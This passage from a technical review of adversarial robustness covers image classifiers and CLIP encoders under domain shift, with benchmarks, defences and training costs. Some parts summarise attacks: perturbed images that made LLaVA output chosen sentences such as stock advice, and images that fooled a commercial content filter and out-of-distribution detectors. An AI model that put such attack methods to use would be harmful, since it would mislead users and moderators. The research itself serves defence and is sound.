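can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and 90% of the votes, $R$ is about 0.32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers drew 100,000 noisy copies to estimate $p$, and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. A related method, DeformRS, varies a rotation angle, a shift or a scale factor instead of the pixels, and so certifies the answer against those changes.

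On PACS, the average certified radius for pixel changes was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain. Alhamoud and colleagues describe this as an average over correctly classified images, so it leaves out the loss of clean accuracy, which made up the larger part of the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack.

The certificates seem to carry over because tolerance to noise does. With strong noise added to the target images, a network trained without noise classified 21% of them correctly, while one trained with that noise classified 69%. At the unseen hospital, the gap in certified accuracy for pixel changes was four times as large as on PACS. This agrees with the AutoAttack results, where the hospital network's resistance also fell much further.

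### Does visual similarity predict the loss?

An engineer would like to know in advance which domains are safe. A natural guess is that robustness carries over best between images that look alike, and the usual measure of likeness between two sets of images is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to grade image generators. It passes both sets through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and compares the features that come out:

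$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_s-\mu_t\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_s\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The vectors $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the average features of the source and target images. The matrices $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the features vary around those averages, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is zero when the two sets have the same average and variation, and a higher FID means the sets are less similar.

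Alhamoud and colleagues held out each PACS domain in turn, measured its FID from the other three, and compared this with the change in average certified radius. Neither FID nor R-FID, a variant designed to be more robust, predicted the change. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains (FID 34.3), yet robustness carried over to them best. Against shifts of the image, the average certified radius was larger on the unseen photographs than on the source images.

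One likely reason is that the backbone had already learned from ImageNet photographs, in which case photographs were missing only from the later training. FID is also computed without the labels or the classifier under test. Pale sketches may look very different from photographs but contain few details that could mislead a network.

The evidence covers only certified robustness on four target domains from one collection. It shows that a low FID does not guarantee that robustness will carry over, but it is too limited to rule out a useful relation between FID and robustness across many domains or under ordinary attacks.

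### Hundreds of robust models on altered and newly collected images

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested far more models, 706 in total. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. Nearly all were trained to resist small pixel changes on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Unlike the networks in the Alhamoud experiments, each model was trained on a single source domain.

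The benchmark tests classifiers on 23 distribution shifts. Fifteen are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The other eight are separate image collections, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 group, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are fresh samples from the same pool as CIFAR-10, CINIC contains shrunken ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR10-R contains artistic renditions. The ImageNet group has a fresh sample, a set of pictures that ordinary networks usually misclassify, a set of artistic renditions, and ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints. The overall score gives equal weight to the average over corruptions and the average over collections.

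The researchers attacked each model again on every altered set. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On unaltered images, the models' robust accuracy under MM5 differed from that under AutoAttack by 0.16 points on average. On corrupted images, which they checked for ten models, the difference was at most 0.4 points.

On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255, by 20 points for CIFAR-10 models with an L2 budget, and by 27 points for ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. Some changes caused much larger drops. CIFAR-10 models with the L∞ budget lost 30 points in fog, 32 under altered contrast and 38 on artistic renditions.

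The table gives figures for a few of the models, again in per cent. BDM trains on extra images from a diffusion model, and FBF is a fast form of adversarial training. HAT and HE (hypersphere embedding) are other variants of adversarial training.

| Model | Clean, source | Robust, source | Clean, shifted | Robust, shifted | Robust, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
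| HAT, CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| HE, CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 53.8 | 66.9 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| FBF, CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 43.3 | 64.9 | 25.3 | 24.8 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.9 | 59.8 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 29.9 |

Splitting the losses in robust accuracy as in the PACS example shows different causes here too. BDM loses 26.3 points, about half through lower clean accuracy and half through weaker resistance to attack. Swin-L loses 36.2 points, 25.1 of them because it misclassifies many of the shifted images even without an attack.

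Li and colleagues stress that the models with the highest robust accuracy on the source domain lose the most percentage points on shifted images, and they describe this as diminishing returns. But BDM, the stronger model, keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy on shifted images than FBF does (63% versus 58%).

### How well the source score predicts the rest

For each image shift, Li and colleagues plotted every model's robust accuracy on the shifted images against its robust accuracy on the source images and fitted a straight line. For most shifts, the line explained more than 90% of the variation between models (R² above 0.9). Researchers already knew of such a trend for clean accuracy, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes across many datasets and kinds of network. Li and colleagues argue that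 the trend did not have to hold for robust accuracy, since improving one accuracy often lowers the other.

The trend has three practical limits. Clean accuracy at the source did not predict robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images, so the source test has to include attacks. The trend was also weaker for artistic renditions, noise, fog and contrast, and weaker still when the researchers left out the poorest models, so it is least reliable among the models people would want to use. Finally, some individual models fall far below the trend line. One HAT model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, against an average loss of 9. Other versions of HAT did not show this drop, so Li and colleagues suspect that something in that one training run caused it.

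Each new target domain also needs its own fitted line, which requires labelled images from that domain. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that clean accuracy on the source domain was the best single predictor of clean accuracy on other domains, but that for some dataset pairs every model did badly, whatever its source accuracy. TerraIncognita looks like such a case for robust accuracy.

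Unlabelled images may be enough to predict a model's robust accuracy on a new domain. Li and colleagues counted how often two robust models gave the same answer to attacked images. Agreement on the source domain predicted agreement on CIFAR-10.1 with an R² of 0.99, and agreement under impulse noise with an R² of 0.95. They take this as a sign that a method for forecasting clean accuracy without labels will also work for robust accuracy.

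The researchers then extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy at the source. Such a model would reach 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images with the L∞ budget and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain at the source adds about one point on the foggy images. These upper limits are rough, because the best ImageNet model in the benchmark has a robust accuracy of about 60%, so the line extends 40 points beyond it. The benchmark's models date from 2023 or earlier, but its best CIFAR-10 score, 70.7%, is three points below the top of the April 2026 leaderboard, so the newer model is still close to the range the researchers used to fit the lines.

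Few techniques lifted a model clearly above the trend line. Li and colleagues measured this as the model's robust accuracy minus the robust accuracy that the line predicts. Extra training images raised one network's robust accuracy on shifted images from 35.9% to 42.8%, but the line predicts almost all of that gain from the network's higher robust accuracy on source images. Methods designed for corrupted images did not help by themselves. CARD-Deck, the leader on RobustBench's corruption table, classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly without an attack but only 0.5% under attack.

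### Do the two studies disagree?

Alhamoud and colleagues say that robustness generalises to unseen domains, while Li and colleagues describe a severe generalisation problem, but their measurements differ less than their conclusions. In the first study, networks with PGD training lost between 12 and 22 points on four of the five collections. In the second, the average drop on CIFAR-10 was 18 points. Alhamoud and colleagues compare the score in the new domain with the near-zero score of an undefended network, while Li and colleagues compare it with the score in the source domain. A robust classifier in a new domain usually does much better than an undefended one, but much worse than its own test results suggest.

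These results don't show whether training on several domains reduces the loss. The first study used a smaller budget, ImageNet weights and different images, any of which could hide such an effect or produce a similar one. A fair test would be to train one network on a single PACS domain and another on three, with the same number of images and budget, and attack both on the remaining domain.

### When the attack changes instead of the images

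OODRobustBench also tests models on the same images with different attacks. It tests CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ changes of up to 8/255 on L∞ changes of up to 12/255, on changes limited by L2 size, and on four attacks without a per-pixel limit. ReColor alters colours, StAdv moves pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a measure of how different two images look to people. The average loss was again 18 points for these models and 22 for ImageNet models, but 42 for CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 changes.

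Robust accuracy under the original attack predicted the results for the larger budget, the other norm and ReColor fairly well. It barely predicted the results for LPA and StAdv, with an R² close to zero for CIFAR-10 models with L∞ training. The choice of model can therefore depend on the attack. HE ranked 70th under the attack used in training but third overall once the changed images and attacks were included, because it scored 46.2% under new attacks. That score needs confirmation, since the researchers' comparison with AutoAttack covered only attacks with a pixel limit.

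### Attacks that start from images outside the label set

An attacker can start from an image that belongs to none of the model's classes. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered such images until the classifier gave them a label of the attacker's choice with high confidence. For instance, a CIFAR-10 model might classify an altered image of random noise as an aeroplane.

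They tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, using PGD at 8/255. The attacker's target was a random label in one test and the label to which the network gave the lowest probability in the other. The success rate is the share of images that the network classified as the target label.

| Starting images | Success, random label (%) | Success, least likely label (%) |
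|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| Internet photographs | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| VOC12 (photographs) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5.1 | 0.0 |

The often-quoted fourfold increase in attack success was measured with random noise as the input. Photographs roughly doubled the success rate, and handwritten digits lowered it. When the attacker needs the least likely label, using images from an unfamiliar domain adds at most seven percentage points. The effect also depends on the model. On a robust MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate for a random target label rose from 1.5% with digits to 99.3% with VOC12 photographs.

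Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer when its training images are changed slightly, but these attacks start from very different images. Certified training has the same limitation, so an MNIST network's guarantee still holds for digits but doesn't cover photographs. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, a certified MNIST network gave the label the attacker had picked at random for 0.6% of attacked digits and 72.1% of attacked ImageNet pictures.

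None of these figures measures a loss of robust accuracy, because a prediction can't be right or wrong when the image has no correct label. The danger depends on whether strange images can reach the model. They rarely would on an enclosed production line, but a public service has to accept any image. Sehwag and colleagues altered 30 harmless images so that a commercial content filter from the company Clarifai classified them as explicit, gory or otherwise objectionable. They had no access to the model's weights and used about 3,000 queries on average. Doing this on a large scale could overwhelm human moderators with false alarms.

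Attackers can also fool detectors designed to reject unfamiliar images. ODIN, which relies on the classifier's confidence, caught more than 78% of unaltered foreign images. Under attacks of size 8/255, it missed 69% to 82% of the photographs, because an attack that raises the classifier's confidence also makes ODIN more likely to accept the image. Sehwag and colleagues had more success when they added a "background" class for foreign images and included it in the adversarial training. They report that this made the network more robust even to kinds of foreign image absent from its training.

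## Robust image-text models used on many domains

A classifier trained on the drawings and photographs in PACS cannot identify a tumour in a tissue slide because it has no label for one. Image-text models take their labels as words, so one network can classify aircraft, textures or satellite images. If that network resists attacks, its robustness might carry over to each new domain without further training.

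### How CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its image encoder φ turns an image into a list of numbers, the image's features, and its text encoder ψ turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training brought the features of matching images and texts close together. To sort metal housings, an engineer writes one phrase per label, such as "a photo of a scratched housing" and "a photo of an intact housing". CLIP then chooses the phrase whose features are most similar to those of the image:

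$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\,\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here $t_k$ is the phrase for label $k$. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images from the target domain. To move to another domain, the engineer only has to write new phrases.

An attacker who can alter only the image has to mislead the image encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a large, undefended version of CLIP on 13 image datasets. Its average accuracy was 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% on images attacked at ε = 2/255. People can build new CLIP classifiers by writing new phrases, so one robust image encoder could protect them all. In contrast, the robust ImageNet backbones used for fine-tuning need at least a new final layer for each task. According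 to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), robustness from adversarial fine-tuning transfers to other classification datasets without more training.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder as well as a robust image encoder. This matters most where outsiders supply the text, as in image search, and less in a factory, where the engineer writes the text and the attacker never changes it.

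### TeCoA: adversarial training against a list of labels

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, dates from 2022. It fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet and leaves the text encoder as it is. The loss for an image $z$ with the correct label $y$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}(z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

The sum runs over the phrases for all ImageNet classes. The procedure is the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, with text features in place of a final layer. PGD changes an image so that its features move away from the correct phrase and towards the wrong ones, and training then updates the image encoder to move them back.

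Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in it. First, the loss uses only the ImageNet phrases, so training can distort the features of anything those phrases don't describe. With training at 4/255, clean accuracy stayed at 75% on ImageNet but fell from 77.9% to 37.9% on a collection of car models. Second, the cosine ignores the magnitude of the features, which can therefore drift during training. This drift doesn't harm a zero-shot classifier, but it does harm a language model that takes the features directly as input.

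### FARE: keeping attacked features near the original ones

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues proposed instead, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$, and trains the new encoder φ to give attacked images the features that the original gave the clean ones:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

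FARE uses ten steps of PGD to search for the image $z$ whose features are furthest from the original ones, then updates the network to reduce that distance. The clean image is also within the perturbation budget, so a low loss means that its features have barely changed too. Shafahi and colleagues penalised changes in clean features to preserve the robustness of an already robust network. FARE applies the penalty to attacked images, which also makes the network robust in the first place.

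Staying close to the original features also preserves the comparison with text. For any phrase $t$, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\ \|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

If the original features have length 10 and the new ones differ from them by 0.5, the image's similarity to any phrase can change by at most 0.1. The bound holds even for phrases that were not used in training, which TeCoA does not account for. However, it does not limit how much the features will differ on a new kind of image, because training reduces that difference only on the training images.

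Fine-tuning CLIP with FARE took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to originally train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. FARE needs no labels, so a factory could in principle run it on unlabelled pictures of its own parts.

They also put the new encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to process them, without retraining anything else. One attack tried to make LLaVA produce one of six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 10,000 steps per image at 4/255. It succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, but never with FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255. LLaVA's captions of clean images were better with FARE than with TeCoA.

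### CARE merges two robust encoders

TeCoA tends to be stronger on the classes it trained on, and FARE on new ones. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, combine them in a method called CARE. Training starts from three copies of CLIP's image encoder: one learns with the TeCoA loss, one with the FARE loss, and the third collects the result. For each batch:

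1. PGD takes five steps to find a shared starting perturbation that disturbs both the first encoder's label scores and the second encoder's features.
2. Each encoder continues from there with five PGD steps of its own, using its own loss.
3. Each encoder updates its weights. An extra term pulls the TeCoA encoder's features on clean images towards those of the FARE encoder, and the FARE encoder's label scores towards those of the TeCoA encoder.
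4. The third encoder moves slightly towards the average of the other two:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{CARE}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\mathrm{CARE}}+0.001\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_{\mathrm{TeCoA}}+\theta_{\mathrm{FARE}}\big)$$

Averaging works only if the two sets of weights stay close, and the extra terms are meant to keep them close. An earlier two-network method periodically replaced both sets with their average. When Nguyen and colleagues tried that on a smaller encoder, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 1.7 points lower on ImageNet and 0.6 points lower on other collections, so the extra terms help slightly.

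The merged encoder is more robust on unfamiliar datasets than either of the two encoders it merges. At 4/255 it averages 34.5%, against 28.4% for the TeCoA encoder trained alongside it and 33.3% for the FARE one. Training took 83 hours on four A100 graphics processors, compared with 48 for TeCoA alone and 50 for FARE alone, and used about twice as much memory. Once trained, it runs as a single encoder and needs the same amount of computation as the original.

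### Accuracy on each collection

The table gives the large encoder's clean accuracy, then its robust accuracy at 4/255. All three defences fine-tuned the encoder on ImageNet at 4/255, without using any of the other collections. The undefended encoder has 0.0% robust accuracy on every collection.

| Images | Undefended, clean | TeCoA | FARE | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used in training) | 74.9 | 75.2 / 44.3 | 70.4 / 33.3 | 78.1 / 47.1 |
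| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 99.3 | 93.4 / 74.3 | 96.0 / 74.4 | 98.1 / 79.8 |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 83.3 | 78.4 / 60.9 | 84.7 / 64.1 | 82.7 / 64.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 93.2 | 76.1 / 55.2 | 87.1 / 50.7 | 83.5 / 59.0 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 87.9 | 74.3 / 41.9 | 80.2 / 40.6 | 82.2 / 46.7 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 59.6 | 54.2 / 34.2 | 56.7 / 30.9 | 60.3 / 38.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 79.6 / 37.1 | 77.7 / 34.6 | 92.2 / 43.3 |
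| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 50.3 / 21.5 | 56.5 / 20.2 | 70.0 / 26.0 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 38.4 / 12.4 | 58.1 / 12.5 | 48.8 / 12.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 37.9 / 8.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 48.9 / 8.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 31.8 | 11.8 / 2.1 | 22.0 / 2.6 | 14.0 / 3.1 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.2 | 38.0 / 16.4 | 43.8 / 17.3 | 47.7 / 20.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 62.6 | 22.5 / 6.6 | 18.3 / 11.1 | 25.0 / 11.6 |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 52.0 | 50.0 / 44.0 | 50.0 / 50.2 | 55.4 / 34.4 |
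| Average without ImageNet | 73.1 | 54.2 / 31.9 | 61.1 / 32.4 | 62.2 / 34.5 |

All three defences fail on satellite images. The best robust accuracy on EuroSAT is 11.6%, while always giving the same answer would score about 10%, because the dataset has ten kinds of land cover. Most of the accuracy is lost before any attack, since fine-tuning on ImageNet cut clean accuracy from 62.6% to 25.0% at best. A network can do much better on satellite images if it trains on the target dataset. The best network that Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned on the Land-Use collection stayed above 80% in every test.

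The medical figures look much better but are less meaningful. PCAM tests whether a model can tell if a tissue slide contains a tumour. Half the slides do, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% even under attack, as with the CAMELYON17 slides. FARE's 50.0% clean and 50.2% robust accuracy fit that pattern. The original CLIP reaches only 52.0%, so it had hardly any ability for a defence to protect. CARE seems to do worst under attack, but that is partly because it does not always give the same answer. Without PCAM, the robust averages of TeCoA and FARE are both about 31%, while CARE's stays at 34.5%.

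Results on the texture dataset DTD give evidence that robustness transfers. CARE classifies 47.7% of the clean images correctly and 20.3% of the attacked ones, while guessing among the 47 labels, such as "striped" and "cracked", would score about 2%. But attacks overturn more than half of CARE's correct answers on DTD, compared with fewer than one in five on STL-10, whose objects resemble those in ImageNet.

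None of the 13 collections is industrial. DTD comes closest, but naming the texture that fills a picture is easier than finding a hairline scratch on a part. The results for cars and aircraft, where the labels differ in small details, suggest that robustness may also be poor in inspection. Robust accuracy on aircraft is about 3% at best. A factory would first have to check whether plain CLIP can tell its good parts from its bad ones, since the PCAM results show that it may not.

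Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Nguyen and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per collection. The ranking also depends on the training set-up. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that its method, TGA, beat FARE by 23.84 points in robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255, but lost 3.41 points on clean images. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained both methods on ImageNet at 4/255 with a smaller encoder, average accuracy under attack on the unfamiliar collections was 23.5% for FARE and 23.3% for TGA. CARE had the highest average, 25.6%, but on attacked ImageNet images it scored 25.4%, compared with 28.6% for TeCoA.

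### A theoretical case for training robustly once

These experiments leave open whether robust pretraining can be enough, or whether each new task needs its own adversarial training to reach the best possible result. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that robust pretraining can be enough in a simplified setting. The model adapts by in-context learning, which means it receives a few clean, labelled examples of the new task as part of its input and its weights do not change. It then has to classify an attacked input.

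Every task has two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and generates its inputs by the rule

$$x = y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

The vector $a$ comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which are the same for all tasks. Only the rotation $U$ differs. The attacker may move $x$ by a limited distance, measured in the L2 norm and smaller than the length of μ, since a larger move could erase the difference between the labels. For this family of tasks, the best robust classifier takes the sign of $w^{\top}x$, where

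$$w = U\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

The number τ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. Each feature's average contribution to the score is its weight times its mean, which is 1 for both, so the faint second feature counts as much as the first. But an attacker can cancel the second feature with a shift of only 0.1. With τ = 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, the average contributions become 0.5 and about 0.01, and the classifier relies almost entirely on the first feature.

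This formula also suggests why one training run can serve all the tasks. Only the rotation $U$ changes from task to task, and it can be inferred from the examples. The right τ is the same for every task, so adversarial pretraining can build it into the weights.

Kumano's model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ examples of the new task, its robust error exceeds the lowest error that any classifier could achieve by an amount on the order of

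$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

The gap closes only if both numbers grow. The network also needs enough layers, but no more than one for each distinct level of variance among the useful features. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless all the useful features have the same variance. If they do, τ shrinks all the weights equally and changes no decision.

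In this setting, a robust model can still lose clean accuracy, even with unlimited data, and it needs more examples. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

The assumptions leave out most of the differences between real image domains. A new camera, tissue type or material would change the means and variances, not just rotate them, and Kumano identifies tasks with their own means and covariances as an open problem. The assumptions of Gaussian data and a linear transformer also don't hold for real images and practical models.

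A small test with real photographs relaxes the last two assumptions. It used six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention, and two-way classification tasks made from classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, only slightly above the 50% that always giving the same answer would score, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. The classes were new, but both collections consist of everyday photographs. Kumano says that the practical value at the scale of today's large models remains unknown.

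### Shared weaknesses

If hospitals, factories and websites all build on the same robust encoder, an attacker who defeats it once may be able to defeat all of them. Ordinary public backbones also carry this risk. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, fine-tuned 352 classifiers from 21 families of public backbones and attacked them using only the public weights. Their attack pushes an image's features as far as possible from their original values without knowing the final task, and it was nearly as strong as a white-box attack. FARE should help here because it trains against a nearly identical attack, but the study only tested backbones without adversarial training.

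Robust models seem to share weaknesses even when their weights differ. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs adversarially on ImageNet and kept an ordinary version of each. They made attack images on four small designs and tested them on eight larger ones. Robust targets correctly classified 48.09% of the images made on ordinary models, but only 13.16% of those made on other robust models. Ordinary targets scored 32.88% and 26.58%, respectively. This is probably because robust networks rely on similar, meaningful parts of a picture, so an attack has to change those parts, which also misleads other networks.

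The budget in that experiment was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that such large changes can damage a picture enough to mislead many models, whether or not the models share a weakness. They repeated the comparison at 4/255 and counted only images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. Images made with plain PGD on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks on each classifier succeeded 14% to 42% of the time. Attacks therefore did transfer between robust models, but far less than the results at 16/255 suggest.

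Wang and colleagues also tested the encoders by fitting each one to the same LLaVA model and asking it questions about images. SimCLIP, like FARE, is a training method that uses no labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the attack made wrong at 4/255.

| Attack images made on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (undefended) | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
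| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Adversarial images made on plain CLIP are almost harmless to the robust encoders, as Schlarmann and colleagues also found. Testing with only these images would be a static evaluation and would make the defences look nearly perfect. However, images made on FARE are about 90% as effective against SimCLIP as images made on SimCLIP itself. Between FARE and TeCoA, which use different losses, transferred images are about half as effective as images made on the target model.

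The low success rates partly answer the objection, since no attack transferred between robust encoders overturned more than 12% of the correct answers. But the attack was deliberately simple. It overturned only 35.0% of the correct answers with plain CLIP, whereas the stronger attack of Schlarmann and colleagues cut LLaVA's accuracy on the same collection of questions to 0.0% at the same budget. With FARE, their attack cut accuracy from 68.3% to 30.5%. A stronger attack might therefore also transfer more often.

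Sharing a robust encoder is still safer than sharing an ordinary one, which fails completely under a direct attack. The objection applies more strongly to the idea that keeping a private system's weights secret protects it. If the system's encoder is public, or similar to a public one, it is prudent to plan with the white-box figures. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers give defences different weaknesses as well as making each one more robust. CARE may make this harder, because it merges the two kinds of training whose differences roughly halved the transfer.

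## What adversarial training costs in computation

Hospitals, factories and websites may share a robust encoder despite its weaknesses, because training their own robust networks takes a lot of computation. Part of that computation is inherent in adversarial training, and the rest comes from the larger networks, larger image collections and longer runs used so far to reach high robust accuracy.

### Counting the passes in one update

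In ordinary training, each update takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the answer and its loss, and the backward pass computes how the loss would change with each weight. A PGD step also takes a forward and a backward pass, but it uses the gradient for the pixels. If the attack takes $K$ steps, the trainer runs $K+1$ pairs of passes per update instead of one:

$$C_{\text{adversarial}} \approx (K+1)\,C_{\text{ordinary}}$$

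Adversarial training with the ten steps usual on CIFAR-10 takes about 11 times as long as standard training. This is consistent with the result for the anomaly detector COBRA, whose training took 10.6 times as long with ten-step PGD as without it.

A more detailed count gives a somewhat lower factor. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use one forward pass as the unit of computation. The backward pass of a weight update takes about two units. The backward pass of an attack step takes about one, because the weights stay fixed and fewer gradients are needed. An ordinary update therefore takes 3 units and each PGD step takes 2, so adversarial training with $K$ steps takes $(2K+3)/3$ times as much computation as ordinary training, or 7.7 times for ten steps.

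The TRADES loss, which compares the model's outputs for clean and attacked images, takes a little more computation. Its ten attack steps take 20 units, computing the clean image's output to guide the attack takes 1, computing the two outputs in the loss takes 2, and the backward pass over both images takes 4. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

Reducing $K$ is the most direct way to save computation. *Generalist++* (2025) describes adversarial training on large datasets as still limited by the computation it needs, and uses three steps instead of ten on ImageNet. By the simple rule, that lowers the factor from 11 to 4. Single-step and "free" adversarial training reduce computation further. Once trained, the network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design.

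### Larger networks, more images and longer runs

The factor of $K+1$ compares two runs with the same network and the same number of updates. Robust networks have also grown, and they see far more images. For the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) is close to

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of images seen, counting repeats. The usual rule for ordinary training of language models is $6ND$. The coefficient is much larger here because adversarial training adds attack steps and these convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in an image.

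The table applies this formula to three WideResNet networks, all trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The details of the two older networks come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025).

| Network | Year | Weights | Images seen | FLOPs | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2022 | 36 million | 20 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 61.51 |
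| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 267 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71 |

Both networks trained against attacks, but the last took about 250 times as much computation as the first because it had ten times as many weights and trained on 25 times as many images. For a team aiming at the record, the attack steps therefore add less computation than the larger network and the extra images.

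CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the 500 million are mostly synthetic images from diffusion models. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) consider the computation needed to generate such images negligible compared with that needed to train on them, and many training runs can reuse the same images. Many recipes also keep a running average of the weights, which doubles the memory needed to store the weights.

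### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and this loss recurs every time someone uses the network. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The third column compares each model with an undefended network of the same or a closely related design, and the fourth includes only exact matches. The last column compares the ten most robust models with the best undefended one.

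| Images and budget | Models | Same or related design | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

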